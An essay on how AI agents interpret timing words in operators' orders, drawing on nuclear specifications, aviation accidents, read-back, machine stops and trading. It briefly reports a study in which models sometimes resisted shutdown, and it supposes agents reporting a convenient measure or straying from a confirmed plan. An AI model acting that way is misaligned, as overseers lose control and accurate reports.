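| A. One system is outside its limit. | A.1 Bring the system back within its limit. | 7 days |
| B. Staff have not completed A.1 in time. | B.1 Complete action B.1, and | 12 hours |
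| | B.2 complete action B.2. | 36 hours |

Suppose staff discover the problem at 09:00 on 1 June. The clock starts then, even if the fault is older, and they have until 09:00 on 8 June to correct it. If they don't, condition B begins and starts two more clocks at the same time. Action B.1 is due within 12 hours, by 21:00 on 8 June, and B.2 within 36 hours, by 21:00 on 9 June. Finishing B.1 early doesn't change the deadline for B.2. Counting the 36 hours from the end of the 12 would put the deadline for B.2 at 09:00 on 10 June, which is 12 hours too late.

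The rules also cover changes in the situation. If staff correct the fault late on 8 June, both conditions end and they may abandon the actions under B. If they find a second fault covered by condition A on 5 June, the original deadline still applies, unless a note in the specification allows a separate deadline for each component.

Procedures with fixed times can still leave some room for judgment. The NRC has approved a scheme that lets a plant use its own risk assessment to justify a longer completion time, up to 30 days. If other equipment fails unexpectedly in the meantime, staff must recalculate the completion time within 12 hours. An operator could give an agent similar freedom by setting a normal deadline, the reasons for which the agent may extend it, and a final limit.

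"Immediately" can appear in the third column in place of a number. The NRC defines it to mean that staff should pursue the action "without delay and in a controlled manner". This sets both pace and manner, so staff can't wait for a more convenient time or use urgency as an excuse for carelessness. The word "pursue" allows an action to take as long as it needs once staff have started it.

If an operator tells an agent to move customers off a failing server immediately, an agent following this definition would start at once but transfer each customer properly instead of cutting connections. Some questions about manner would remain open. Plant staff learn what "controlled" means for each piece of equipment from training and detailed procedures, and an agent would need something similar.

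### One loose order, rewritten

Suppose that an operator tells an agent, "Gradually move our customers to the new billing system, and stop if necessary." A version based on the department's rules might look like this:

1. WHEN it is 22:00 on any night from 1 March, THEN start moving customer accounts to the new billing system, at 500 accounts an hour. You may move the accounts in any order.
2. IF at any time during step 1 more than 5 of the last 500 transfers have failed, THEN finish the transfer in progress, start no more and notify the billing engineer. Wait for the engineer's instruction before you resume.
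3. WHEN it is 04:00, THEN finish the transfer in progress and start no more until 22:00.
4. WHEN all accounts are on the new system, THEN stop applying steps 1 to 3 and notify the billing engineer.

The new version replaces "gradually" with 500 accounts an hour for six hours a night, so a company with 30,000 customers would finish in ten nights if nothing went wrong. It replaces "if necessary" with a failure rate that the agent can measure. It also states how abruptly to stop, who can restart the work and when the instruction expires.

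It still doesn't define a failed transfer, and it is about eight times as long as the original. That effort may be worthwhile for a job that affects every customer, but few operators would write four steps to have one alert silenced. The 1992 guide partly allows for this by letting writers include less detail when a task is frequent or simple and the user is well qualified. Greenwald-Yarnell and colleagues add that detail should increase with the harm an error could do.

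### What the rules leave to the reader

These guides are for people who write procedures, so they don't tell an agent what to do when an operator ignores the advice and writes "gradually". The agent can still use them as a checklist, treating words such as "slowly" and "as needed" as signs that the operator has left something open. It can also apply the U.S. Department of Energy's test of whether a user could perform the procedure without getting more information from people the procedure doesn't mention. If not, the agent either needs a default or has a reason to ask.

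The department acknowledges that its examples "cannot cover every situation". The 1992 guide deals mainly with planned work. The department planned a separate guide for emergency procedures and, until then, told writers to apply the techniques selectively. Its advice is therefore least complete for urgent orders, where timing often matters most.

An agent may not follow even a complete procedure. In *SOP-Bench* (2025), a test with more than 2,000 tasks based on procedures written by human experts, Claude 4 Opus scored 72.4% in one common agent design. *AgentLTL* (2026) checks agents against rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the backup must finish before the restart". Most of the violations it found involved the order of tool use. The same rules can constrain an agent while it runs, so an operator who cares about order can have the harness enforce it.

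For everyday orders, an operator could adapt the department's advice about site-specific verbs and write a glossary of defaults. Each entry would state what a word means when the instruction adds nothing else:

| Word | Default | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | Wait until 18:00, let current work finish, then restart. | Staff use these systems during the day. |
| Silence (an alert) | Silence it for one hour, then turn it back on. | People forget that they silenced it. |
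| Gradually | Change no more than a tenth of the customers each day. | The support team can't handle more complaints than that. |

Matzen would base such definitions on what readers think of first, because a plant has many readers and can't easily change how they all understand a word. With an agent, it makes more sense to start with the people who give the orders. The operator could ask several of them to write down what they expect when they tell the agent to restart something. If their answers are much the same, that can be the default. Otherwise, the operator has to choose one meaning for the glossary and tell everyone, or use the glossary to instruct the agent to ask.

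The column of reasons helps with cases nobody foresaw. Nuclear technical specifications come with a separate volume that explains the purpose of each requirement, and the NRC tells its trainees to always read it before they reach a final conclusion. An agent could use the reasons in a glossary the same way. If the mail server has already crashed when someone writes "restart the mail server" at 11:00, waiting until 18:00 no longer protects anyone's work, so the agent has good grounds to restart it immediately.

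## Spoken orders: accidents, fixed phrases and read-back

A writer can revise a procedure many times before anyone follows it, but pilots and air traffic controllers exchange orders by radio, often in a second language, and may have only seconds to work out what the other person meant. In two well-documented accidents, a few words about timing or urgency meant different things to the speaker and the listener.

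### "At take-off": Tenerife, 1977

On 27 March 1977, two Boeing 747s collided on a runway on the Spanish island of Tenerife, killing 583 people. A 747 from the Dutch airline KLM had begun its take-off while one from Pan Am was still taxiing along the same runway. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's account of the accident, *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121*, low cloud hid the runway from the control tower.

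Before leaving, a crew needs a route clearance, which tells the pilots where to fly once they are in the air, and a take-off clearance, which lets them take off. The KLM copilot reported that the aircraft was ready for take-off and waiting for "our ATC clearance", meaning the route. The controller answered that KLM was "cleared to the Papa beacon" and should turn right "after takeoff". The message gave only the route, but it contained both "cleared" and "takeoff". The annotations in NOVA's *The Final Eight Minutes*, a transcript of the radio and cockpit recordings, suggest that the captain mistook the route clearance for a take-off clearance.

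The captain released the brakes while the copilot was still reading the route back. The copilot finished with "we're now at takeoff", which could mean that the aircraft was waiting at the take-off position or that it was taking off. The controller assumed it was waiting, which was much more likely from the tower's perspective because nobody there had given permission to take off. In hindsight, there was a hint that it was taking off, because KLM had reported that it was ready only 25 seconds earlier and had little reason to do so again. But when Spanish, American and Dutch investigators first listened to the tower recording together, hardly any of them understood that the aircraft was taking off.

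The controller said "Okay" and, about two seconds later, told KLM to stand by for take-off. At the same moment, the Pan Am crew radioed that they were still taxiing down the runway, and a whistling noise in the KLM cockpit made both transmissions hard to hear. The KLM crew then got a clearer cue when the controller asked Pan Am to report leaving the runway and Pan Am agreed. KLM's flight engineer heard this and asked the captain, "Is he not clear, that Pan American?" The captain answered with an emphatic yes, and nobody in the cockpit objected again. The aircraft collided within 15 seconds.

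The copilot's phrase made the tower less likely to notice the captain's mistake in time, but it didn't cause him to take off, because he had already released the brakes. Spain's *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978) lists "inadequate language" only as a contributing factor. It gives the captain's actions as the fundamental cause: he took off without clearance, didn't obey the order to stand by, didn't stop when Pan Am reported its position, and wrongly assured the engineer that the runway was clear. Other factors included strict Dutch limits on working hours, rapidly changing visibility and an airport so crowded that aircraft had to taxi on the runway. Aviation Safety Network quotes another assessment, apparently from the Dutch authorities, which puts more weight on the wording and attributes the misunderstanding to usual terminology that both sides misinterpreted.

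### "Priority": Avianca flight 52, 1990

On 25 January 1990, an Avianca Boeing 707 from Colombia ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 of the 158 people on board. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Avianca, the Airline of Columbia, Boeing 707-321B, HK 2016, Fuel Exhaustion* (1991), controllers had kept the flight circling for a total of about 77 minutes because of bad weather and heavy traffic at New York's Kennedy airport.

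At 20:44, a controller told the crew to expect to circle until 21:05. The first officer replied, "I think we need priority." When the controller asked how long the aircraft could keep circling, the first officer said about five minutes. The controller also asked which other airport the flight could use. The first officer named Boston but said they could no longer get there and "we run out of fuel now".

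"Priority" could mean that the flight needed to stop circling soon, or that it was in an emergency and needed the quickest possible landing. The five-minute limit didn't settle which, because the first officer hadn't said what would happen when it ran out. The controllers thought the aircraft would then have to leave for Boston, but the crew had already used the fuel they needed to get there. The remark about Boston should have corrected this misunderstanding, but one controller was already telephoning the next control centre and didn't hear it. He or she passed on only that the flight could circle for five more minutes. In less than a minute, the controllers cleared the aircraft to Kennedy and believed they had met the request.

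The crew believed that the controllers had understood them. For the next half hour, controllers gave the flight routine treatment, including an extra full turn to space it from other aircraft. In the NTSB's view, this turn should have prompted the crew to question how controllers were treating them. Instead, as the aircraft descended at 21:09, the flight engineer said, "they are giving us priority."

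The first attempt to land failed at 21:23, and the captain told the first officer to declare an emergency. The first officer radioed only that they would try again and were running out of fuel, then assured the captain that the controller knew. Another controller planned to take the aircraft about 15 miles from the airport before turning it back, and asked whether that was "fine with you and your fuel". "I guess so," the first officer replied. He would have found it harder to answer so vaguely if the controller had asked how many minutes of fuel were left. The engines began to fail six minutes later, and the first officer still asked for "priority" instead of declaring an emergency.

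The first officer's use of "priority" may have come from training. Boeing's bulletins told crews to request "priority handling" when fuel was very low. An Avianca captain testified that Boeing's training had given the airline's instructors the impression that "priority" and "emergency" meant the same thing to controllers. But the controllers' handbook defined priority as "precedence, established by order of urgency or importance", and the controllers said the word didn't require a specific response.

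Wording was again only part of the cause. The NTSB also blamed the crew for managing their fuel badly and not using their airline's dispatchers, and the FAA for managing the traffic poorly. Fatigue, stress and a sudden change in the wind contributed to the failed landing, without which the accident would not have happened.

The NTSB listed the lack of standard terms for low fuel as a contributing cause, but board member Christopher Hart disagreed. *1990 — Jan 25, Avianca #52 runs out of fuel and crashes* quotes his argument that "Mayday" and "emergency" were already standard and that the pilots failed to use them. Hart was right that a clear word existed, but the NTSB also wanted pilots and controllers to agree on when to use such words. It suggested, for example, defining "emergency low fuel" to mean that 20 minutes of fuel remained. A crew could then check the fuel gauges against that number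 instead of judging whether the situation was bad enough to use the term.

### Words with a fixed use

After Tenerife, the Spanish investigators recommended keeping the word "take-off" out of route clearances and leaving more time between the route clearance and the take-off clearance. *Runway Incursion .... Tenerife 40th Anniversary*, a discussion among safety researchers, reports that controllers and crews now avoid the word except in the take-off clearance itself. Aerocorner's *Tenerife 1977* adds that they may use it to cancel that clearance. A crew waiting by the runway reports that it is ready for "departure". Because the word is reserved, a captain who hasn't heard "cleared for take-off" can tell that the crew doesn't have permission to go.

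Other timing words also have set uses. The FAA (2026) publishes a glossary so that pilots and controllers understand terms the same way. Angle of Attack's *FAR Decoded* reproduces its definition of "expedite", which controllers use "when prompt compliance is required to avoid the development of an imminent situation". For a climb or descent, the word normally means about the best rate the aircraft can achieve "without requiring an exceptional change in aircraft handling characteristics". The pilot therefore knows both how fast to climb or descend and how abruptly to fly.

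"Immediately" is for a more pressing danger. According to an older copy of the glossary on the website 123ATC, controllers and pilots use it when they need action "to avoid an imminent situation", rather than to prevent one from developing. "Now" means the pilot should begin at once, but according to SKYbrary's *Urgency Instructions and Clearances*, the reason may be precision as well as danger. For example, if an aircraft's compass has failed, the controller can use "now" to time a manoeuvre for the pilot. "When ready" lets the pilot choose when to start.

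| Phrase | When to start | How fast to go |
|---|---|---|
| "Now" | At once | Not stated |
| "Immediately" | At once, because of an imminent danger | Not stated |
| "Expedite" (a climb or descent) | Promptly | About the best rate that normal handling allows |
| "When ready" | When the pilot chooses | Not stated |

These meanings are specific to aviation. At a US nuclear plant, "immediately" also means that staff should act in a controlled manner, which is not part of the aviation definition. So an agent can't assume that a word has the same technical meaning for every operator, and most operators who write "immediately" have no written definition in mind.

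### How read-back works

Fixed phrases don't help if the receiver mishears them, so people also repeat orders back. Snohomish PUD's *Communications*, a set of rules for staff at an electricity utility, describes this as three spoken exchanges:

1. The sender gives the instruction.
2. The receiver repeats it.
3. The sender compares the repetition with what they meant, and either confirms it or gives the instruction again.

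If the sender corrects something, the receiver repeats the new version and the sender checks it again. The receiver should wait for confirmation before acting, because otherwise a correction may come too late. At Tenerife, the captain released the brakes about a second and a half after the copilot began the read-back.

The sender has to listen to the read-back for missing, wrong or extra words. The KLM copilot repeated the route correctly, but the problem was in the few words he added at the end. A sender who expects a correct answer can easily stop listening after the familiar part. "Okay" is a poor confirmation because it doesn't show which part of the message the sender has checked.

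The benefit depends heavily on this third step. If receivers misheard one order in 100 and senders noticed nine out of ten of those errors, one order in 1,000 would go wrong through mishearing. If senders noticed only half, one in 200 would. Neither figure includes orders that the receiver repeats correctly but misunderstands, since the repetition sounds correct.

The Pan Am crew had such a problem on the same runway at Tenerife. The tower told them to leave by the "third" exit on the left. They weren't sure they had heard correctly, so they asked whether the controller wanted the third intersection, and the controller counted "one, two, three" in reply. Everyone now agreed on the word, but the third exit, C-3, required a turn back of about 135 degrees, while the next one, C-4, was much easier. One of the crew wondered aloud whether the controller was counting differently, and they continued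 past C-3. Spain's Secretary of Civil Aviation says the crew should have asked whether the controller meant C-3 or C-4, because their question only repeated the ambiguous word.

### The power grid's rule

The law requires North American power companies to use a form of read-back. The requirement is in *Operating Personnel Communications Protocols* (COM-002-4), a standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes rules for the continent's main power grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, a US regulator, approved it in 2015. The standard partly responds to a recommendation to tighten communications, made after the blackout of August 2003.

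It applies to "operating instructions", which according to FERC (2015) are commands to change or preserve the state, output or input of part of the grid. A discussion of possible options doesn't count, so an engineer who asks what would happen if they disconnected a line hasn't ordered anyone to disconnect it. An agent in a busy chat channel also needs to distinguish commands from discussions of options.

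A person who receives a spoken instruction from one other person must either repeat it, "not necessarily verbatim", and get confirmation, or ask the sender to give it again. The sender must confirm the repetition if it is correct and reissue the instruction if it is wrong. If the receiver doesn't reply or doesn't understand, the sender must take some other action. Companies must also decide which instructions must state a time, and in what format. At least once a year, the organisations that direct the grid must check whether their staff follow the protocol and whether it works.

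During an emergency, regulators allow no exceptions to repeating and checking orders, even though people have the least time then. In comments that NERC (2013) published while drafting the standard, one commenter objected that repeating an order could make a tense situation worse. The regulators evidently judged that a wrong action on the grid would usually be worse than a few seconds' delay. The argument is weaker for an agent, because an operator who isn't watching may take hours to confirm.

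The standard doesn't require the receiver of a written instruction to repeat it. If someone sends a written or spoken instruction to several people at once, they only have to verify that at least one person received it. Exempting written instructions makes sense as far as mishearing is concerned, but text can be as ambiguous as speech, and confirming that a message arrived doesn't show how anyone understood it.

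### The backbrief

The US Army's "backbrief" goes further than repetition. The Army has used the term for two kinds of briefing. In one, held when the commander gives the order, subordinates say what the commander wants them to do and why. In the other, held after they have had time to plan, they explain how they intend to do it. The US Marine Corps uses a similar "confirmation brief", which Marine Corps University's *8-23 Brief Purpose* describes as a way for a commander to find gaps in the plan, compare it with subordinates' own plans and learn how they mean to carry out the mission.

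Suppose that an operator tells an agent, "Take the payment server out of service at 18:00." The operator assumes that customers will be able to finish paying, while the agent intends to cut every connection. The agent could reply in several ways:

| Reply | What the operator can check |
|---|---|
| "Taking the payment server out of service at 18:00." | Whether the agent has the right server and time |
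| "Removing the payment server from use at six this evening." | The same, and whether the agent read 18:00 correctly |
| "At 18:00 I'll cut all connections to the payment server, then switch it off. Payments in progress will fail." | Whether the method and its effects are acceptable |

The operator could honestly confirm either of the first two replies, and the payments would still fail. The last one reveals the misunderstanding because it includes a detail that the agent filled in and the order left out. A backbrief is most useful when it focuses on such choices, since the operator already knows what the order contained.

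A more specific message might have helped in both accidents. If the KLM copilot had said "we have our route and we are starting our take-off", the controller would have had no reason to think the aircraft was waiting. At Kennedy, a controller could have told the Avianca crew that they would join the normal queue and land in about 35 minutes, or later if their first attempt failed. The crew could then have compared that time with their remaining fuel. Neither message would have removed the other causes, and the KLM captain had already started to move.

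A backbrief takes time, and the commander has to know enough to spot a bad plan. Subordinates may also leave out a choice that seems too obvious to mention, much as the commander did when giving the order.

### What carries over to software agents

The distinction between a route and permission to take off also applies to agents. An operator who reads a plan to move a database and replies "looks good" has approved the method but may not have told the agent to start, though in many offices the reply would mean both. If the move is hard to reverse, the harness can require a separate command to begin, with a word that nobody uses while discussing the plan. In its own messages, the agent can write "ready to move the database" or "moving the database now", which are hard to confuse, instead of "at the migration step", which could mean either.

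Agents that pass work to one another could also repeat the mistake made with Avianca's message, when the controller reduced several remarks to "five more minutes" and left out the most important fact. An agent that delegates part of a job can attach the operator's exact words to its summary, so that the second agent can check whether the summary has lost a deadline or a condition. Neither agent should treat ordinary progress as proof that the other understood. The Avianca crew made that mistake when they took a routine descent for special treatment.

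Messages can cross in software as well as on the radio. An operator may send "wait" just as an agent sends "starting". Safety engineers designed a device to prevent simultaneous radio transmissions, but according to *Runway Incursion .... Tenerife 40th Anniversary*, no authority made it compulsory and airlines opposed it because of its cost. An agent's harness can address the problem more easily by checking for new messages just before any action that is hard to undo.

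Other benefits of read-back depend on a person listening at the time. A controller who hears a pilot repeat the wrong altitude can correct it in seconds. An agent that posts a backbrief at 03:00 and waits for confirmation needs a fallback if none comes, just as the grid's rule requires the sender to take another action when a receiver doesn't answer.

Exact repetition is also weaker evidence of understanding from an agent than from a pilot. A pilot who repeats an altitude correctly has probably heard it correctly, but a language model can copy an instruction perfectly and still choose the wrong method. Even after giving a detailed backbrief, an agent may not do what it said it intended. If the harness can compare the agent's commands with the plan the operator confirmed, it can stop an agent that said it would let payments finish but then tries to cut the connections.

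## Two orders worked through: "shut it down" and "reduce exposure"

Engineers who build machinery have to decide in advance how a machine should stop when someone presses the button. They follow an international standard, IECEE's *IEC 60204-1:2016* (2016), which covers the electrical equipment of machines that can't be carried by hand while working. The standard divides stops into three categories, which match the main ways an agent could carry out "shut it down".

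### Three ways to stop

*Stop-categories (EN 60204)*, by the motor manufacturer Lenze, describes what happens to a motor in each category. In category 0, the power goes off and the motor coasts to a halt or a brake stops it. In category 1, the motor slows to a standstill under control before the power goes off. In category 2, the motor slows the same way, but the power stays on and the control system continues to monitor the motor's position. The standard, as quoted by JVL, another manufacturer, describes category 0 as "an uncontrolled stop" because nothing guides the machine once the power is off.

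Programs can stop in similar ways. Kubernetes, a system that many companies use to run programs across groups of machines, starts with a controlled stop and ends with an abrupt one if necessary. Suppose an operator deletes a "pod", which is one or more programs that run together. By default:

1. Kubernetes marks the pod as terminating and starts a grace period of 30 seconds. The pod stops receiving regular traffic.
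2. If the operator has set up a clean-up command, Kubernetes runs it. This uses part of the 30 seconds.
3. Kubernetes sends a termination signal. A well-written program responds by finishing its open connections, saving what it needs and exiting.
4. When the 30 seconds are over, Kubernetes sends a kill signal, which ends anything still running.

The termination signal gives a healthy program time to finish, but an agent that sent only that signal could wait forever for a frozen program, which has to be stopped with the kill signal. Sending only the kill signal would destroy work that a healthy program needed two more seconds to finish.

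The grace period is a guess about how long the work takes. The Kubernetes default is 30 seconds, which cuts off a payment that takes 45, so an agent can't assume that customers will be able to finish just because the shutdown is called "graceful". The stop can also take longer than 30 seconds, because the full grace period begins again if the software supervising the shutdown restarts partway through.

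| | Machine | Program | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt stop | Category 0: cut the power at once | Send the kill signal | Only what the program had already saved |
| Controlled stop | Category 1: slow down, then cut the power | Send the termination signal and wait | Finished work, with nothing running |
| Pause | Category 2: slow down and keep the power on | Refuse new work but keep the program running | The program and its memory, ready to resume |

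A controlled stop can be fast. The robot controller in ManualsLib's *Protective stop and emergency stop* defaults to category 1, a controlled stop that cuts the power after about one second. An operator who wants a system off at once may still want a controlled stop, just as "immediately" at a nuclear plant also means "in a controlled manner". Before an agent skips a controlled stop because an order is urgent, it should check how long one would take.

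### When an abrupt stop is dangerous

A machine can injure someone after it loses power. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to stay out of a machine's working area while it coasts to a halt, because entering could kill them. Some machines also need power to stay safe. For example, a crane that lifts steel with an electromagnet drops its load if the current fails.

Stopping a program abruptly can do similar damage. Suppose a trading program buys shares and then sells a related contract to protect the firm if their price falls. If an agent kills the program between the two trades, the firm owns the shares without the protection and is in more danger than before.

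The quickest command may also leave the operator least sure that anything has stopped. An operator can tell Kubernetes to skip the grace period, but must also add the "force" option. Kubernetes then deletes its record of the pod without waiting for confirmation that the programs have ended, and warns that they may keep running indefinitely. A new pod can start under the same name while they run, so two copies might write to the same data. An agent should check directly that the programs have ended before it reports that the system is down.

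In other cases, delay is the greater danger. If a faulty program is deleting customer records, a 30-second grace period lets it delete more. wenglor's *Stop Category* states that engineers may use categories 0 and 1 when there is danger, but not category 2. The choice between an abrupt stop (category 0) and a controlled one (category 1) depends on whether continuing the work or interrupting it would do more harm.

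An emergency stop must override all other functions without impairing devices that release trapped people, according to iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, which summarises a 2006 standard since replaced by a newer edition. Similarly, an agent that shuts down a company's systems during an attack should try not to disable the login service that engineers need to repair them.

### Refusing new work first

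Often an operator clearly wants a shutdown to begin soon, but nothing in the situation shows which method to use. The agent could then stop accepting new work immediately, leave the machine on and delete nothing. This is a holding step, a quick, reversible action that fits every likely reading of the order and leaves time for the operator to answer.

There is a good case for having the agent, by default, stop the program from accepting new work while it asks the operator how to proceed. Stopping a program, letting it finish, saving its memory and deleting its server all require this step, so the agent makes progress whichever the operator meant. If the operator objects, the agent can let the program accept work again within seconds, whereas it can't restore a deleted server. Asking about timing usually delays a shutdown, but here the shutdown begins before the operator replies.

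But the step can't always be fully undone. Suppose an online shop takes £2,000 an hour and the operator meant "shut it down after we close at 18:00". If the agent refuses new orders from noon, the shop could lose £12,000 in sales, and reopening it won't bring back customers who have bought elsewhere. A paused program can also hold up other programs, for example by keeping a database they need locked.

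It may also be unclear what counts as new work. If a program has sent 4,000 of 10,000 emails when the order arrives, the agent could treat the next email as new work or the whole batch as work in progress. An operator who has just noticed a mistake in the email would be angry to see the other 6,000 go out. And if the work in progress is itself the problem, as with the program deleting records, refusing new work won't stop it.

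Refusing new work is therefore a sensible default only if the operator probably wants the shutdown to begin soon, the current work is harmless, and turning new work away does little harm. A test server usually meets all three conditions. For the shop at noon, the agent should first find out whether the operator meant now or after closing. For the program deleting records, the agent should stop the deletion already under way, abruptly if necessary.

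Whichever method it uses, the agent should describe the result exactly. "The server is refusing new requests but is still running" is safer than "the server is down", because an operator who reads the second message might unplug the machine.

### How long "down" lasts

An operator who writes "shut it down" seldom says whether it should stay down. Kollmorgen, which makes motors and drives, advises that a machine's stop function must have priority over its start functions, and that resetting the stop must not create a hazard. In software, the start functions may be automatic. Many companies use Kubernetes to keep a fixed number of copies of a program running, each in a unit called a pod. As soon as one pod begins to terminate, Kubernetes stops counting it as in service and normally starts another. An agent that deleted the pod and reported success could be wrong within seconds. To keep the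 program off, the agent would have to set the number of copies to zero.

The safer default is to leave the system down until someone with authority orders a restart. If the agent wrongly leaves it off, the operator can usually restart it in minutes, but a wrong restart may bring back the fault that the operator wanted to stop, or start a machine that someone is repairing. Context can still imply a later restart, as in "shut it down for the upgrade."

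A risk of this default is that people forget what they have switched off. The agent can reduce that risk by mentioning the next thing that depends on the system: "The server is off and will stay off until you tell me to start it. Friday's payroll needs it."

Sometimes the "it" in "shut it down" is the agent itself. Google DeepMind researchers found that AI models' compliance with a shutdown partway through a task depended on whether the prompt made clear that stopping took priority over finishing.

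### What "reduce exposure" leaves open

In finance, exposure is how much someone stands to lose if, for example, a price falls. Unlike "shut it down", "reduce exposure" doesn't even specify the end result. The agent has to decide how to measure exposure, how much to reduce it, by what method and how fast.

Suppose a fund owns £60 million of shares in company A. It has also bet £40 million against company B, so it gains if B's shares fall. Traders call the first position "long" and the second "short". The fund's gross exposure is the sum of the two positions, £100 million, and its net exposure is the difference, £20 million.

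A risk-weighted measure multiplies each position by a number that represents how risky it is. If A has a weight of 1 and B has a weight of 0.5, the fund's risk-weighted exposure is 60 + 20 = £80 million. The agent could respond to "reduce exposure" in at least three ways:

| Action | Gross (£m) | Net (£m) | Risk-weighted (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Sell £20m of A | 80 | 0 | 60 |
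| Bet another £20m against B | 120 | 0 | 90 |
| Reduce both positions by £20m | 60 | 20 | 50 |

Betting more against B is a hedge, a position meant to gain when another one loses. It removes the net exposure but increases gross and risk-weighted exposure. It protects the fund only if the two companies' shares move together. If A falls while B rises, the fund loses on both. Reducing both positions lowers gross and risk-weighted exposure, but the fund stands to lose as much as before if all shares fall together. After any of these actions, an agent could honestly report that it had reduced exposure, as long as it chose a measure that the action had reduced.

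An operator can specify the amount more easily by stating the intended result, as the U.S. Department of Energy recommends for "increase". For example, the operator might write, "Make sure we'd lose no more than £500,000 if both shares fell 5%." The fund would currently lose 5% of its £20 million net exposure, or £1 million, so the agent would have to halve the net exposure. The operator would still have to say whether the agent may do that by hedging.

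### The London Whale

In 2012, traders in JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office were told to reduce one measure of risk, and they responded by taking on more positions. They held credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to repay their debts. Rivals nicknamed one trader the "London Whale" because the trades were so large. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, a 2013 report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes the case.

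In December 2011, senior managers told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets, a figure regulators use to set how much capital a bank must hold. The usual method is to sell risky assets, but the traders estimated that selling about a third of the portfolio would cost roughly $500 million.

Instead, from January 2012, they bought contracts that would gain if companies' credit improved, to offset older contracts that would gain if it worsened. The portfolio's net face value tripled from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March. Its risk-weighted assets also rose, so the strategy failed even by the measure the managers had chosen. The bank lost at least $6.2 billion.

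Another measure, the office's "value at risk", did improve. This estimate of how much the office might lose on a bad day fell by half, from $132 million to $66 million, after the bank adopted a new way to calculate it in late January. The traders hadn't made the portfolio any smaller. An agent that can choose how to calculate exposure could likewise reduce the number without reducing the risk.

The managers' instruction was clearer than "reduce exposure" because it named a measure, but it left the method open, and the traders had a reason to avoid the obvious method. Unclear wording was at most part of the problem, since the subcommittee also found that the office had repeatedly exceeded its risk limits and that traders had understated their losses. An operator can still make a similar outcome less likely by naming a second measure that mustn't get worse, as in "reduce our risk-weighted assets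 without making the portfolio larger".

On 23 March 2012, the head of the office, Ina Drew, told the traders to stop trading. Most of the losses came afterwards, because the office still held the positions. Halting new trades keeps a portfolio's exposure from growing but doesn't reduce it. A halt is therefore a useful holding step, but an agent that took no further action wouldn't have carried out the order.

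### How fast to sell

Suppose the operator confirms that the agent should sell an entire holding but doesn't say how quickly. *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions* (Almgren and Chriss, 1999) compares two extremes. Selling everything now has a high but known cost, because a large sale pushes the price down. Selling equal amounts over a longer period costs less on average but exposes the unsold shares to changes in the market price.

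The best pace depends on five quantities. X is the number of shares and T is how many days the agent takes to sell them. The symbol η is how far the price drops for each share per day of selling speed, σ is how much the price typically moves in a day, and λ is the operator's aversion to risk. Using the formulas for cost and variance in *optimal execution*, the calculation for selling at a steady rate goes like this:

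1. The agent sells X/T shares a day, so each share fetches ηX/T less than the market price. Over all X shares, this costs ηX²/T.
2. After t days, the agent still holds X(1 − t/T) shares. The variance of the final proceeds, a measure of how uncertain they are, is σ² times the square of this holding, summed over the whole period. That comes to σ²X²T/3.
3. Multiplying the variance by λ expresses the risk as a cost, λσ²X²T/3.
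4. The total is ηX²/T + λσ²X²T/3. The first part falls as T grows and the second part rises. The total is lowest where its slope, −ηX²/T² + λσ²X²/3, is zero, which gives T = √(3η/(λσ²)).

The best T halves if the price becomes twice as volatile or if λ quadruples. T doubles if the shares are harder to sell, so that η is four times as large.

Take a million shares at £50 each, whose price typically moves £1 a day. Selling at a rate of a million shares a day would lower the price by 30p. The table gives the best T for three operators who differ only in their aversion to risk.

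| λ (per £1 million) | Best T | Average cost of pushing the price down | Typical variation in the proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 6 days | £50,000 | £1.41 million |
| 0.1 | 3 days | £100,000 | £1 million |
| 0.4 | 1.5 days | £200,000 | £0.71 million |

All three operators could have written "reduce exposure". The agent can estimate η and σ from market data, but λ describes the operator, and Almgren and Chriss call the choice "partly subjective". Ignoring risk is also a choice, because it sets λ to zero. Selling more slowly is then always cheaper, and the agent never has a reason to finish.

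Few operators could state their λ, but many could choose between rows of the table. The agent could ask, "Would you pay about £100,000 more to finish in a day and a half instead of three days, which would cut the typical variation from £1 million to about £700,000?" It could also infer λ from an earlier sale. If the operator chose to take three days under the same market conditions, the formula gives a λ of 0.1. But an operator who sells after bad news may be less willing to take risks than they were during the earlier sale.

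The formula simplifies by assuming a steady rate of sale, which isn't usually the best plan. Almgren and Chriss show that a steady rate has the lowest average cost for a given period, but that departing from it slightly can reduce risk considerably for very little extra cost. A trader who dislikes risk sells faster at the beginning, while the holding is largest. Almgren and Chriss's basic model also assumes that past price changes don't help predict future ones.

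News can make a plan out of date. If a company is due to announce its earnings during the sale, Almgren and Chriss recommend following one plan until the announcement and choosing the next once the results are out. For unexpected events, they recommend watching the market and reacting quickly. An agent that has agreed on a pace with its operator should therefore also agree on what would justify changing it.

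### Giving discretion openly

Stockbrokers have a standard way to tell whether a customer wants them to choose the timing. Their US regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), explains in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Rule 606 of Regulation NMS* that a "not held" order typically gives the broker discretion over price and time, while a broker must typically try to carry out a "held" order immediately.

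The law firm Davis Polk notes that most "not held" orders are large ones from institutions, while individual investors typically submit "held" orders. The formula helps explain why, since both costs grow with the square of the number of shares, which makes pace matter far more for large sales. In the example, someone who sold only 100 shares over three days would lose about a tenth of a penny by pushing the price down, so they would gain almost nothing from choosing the time carefully.

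An agent that receives "reduce exposure" can't tell whether the operator is leaving the pace to its judgment or forgot to mention it. A "not held" order removes that doubt by explicitly giving the broker discretion, but only over price and time. If the customer orders the sale of a million shares in company A, the broker can't sell half of them, or hedge instead as JPMorgan's traders did.

Brokers also have to account for how they handle such orders. Davis Polk explains that the SEC extended customer-specific reports to all "not held" orders, partly so that customers could judge their brokers' performance. An operator could give an agent similar terms: "Sell all our shares in A by Friday. Choose the times yourself, and tell me afterwards how much less we received than the shares were worth when you started." Almgren and Chriss describe that difference as the standard way to measure trading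 costs after a sale, but it reflects luck as well as skill. In the three-day example, the typical variation is ten times the average cost, so the operator would need to compare many sales to conclude that the agent had chosen its times well.

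## Keeping track of time: when to start, how long to wait and when an order expires

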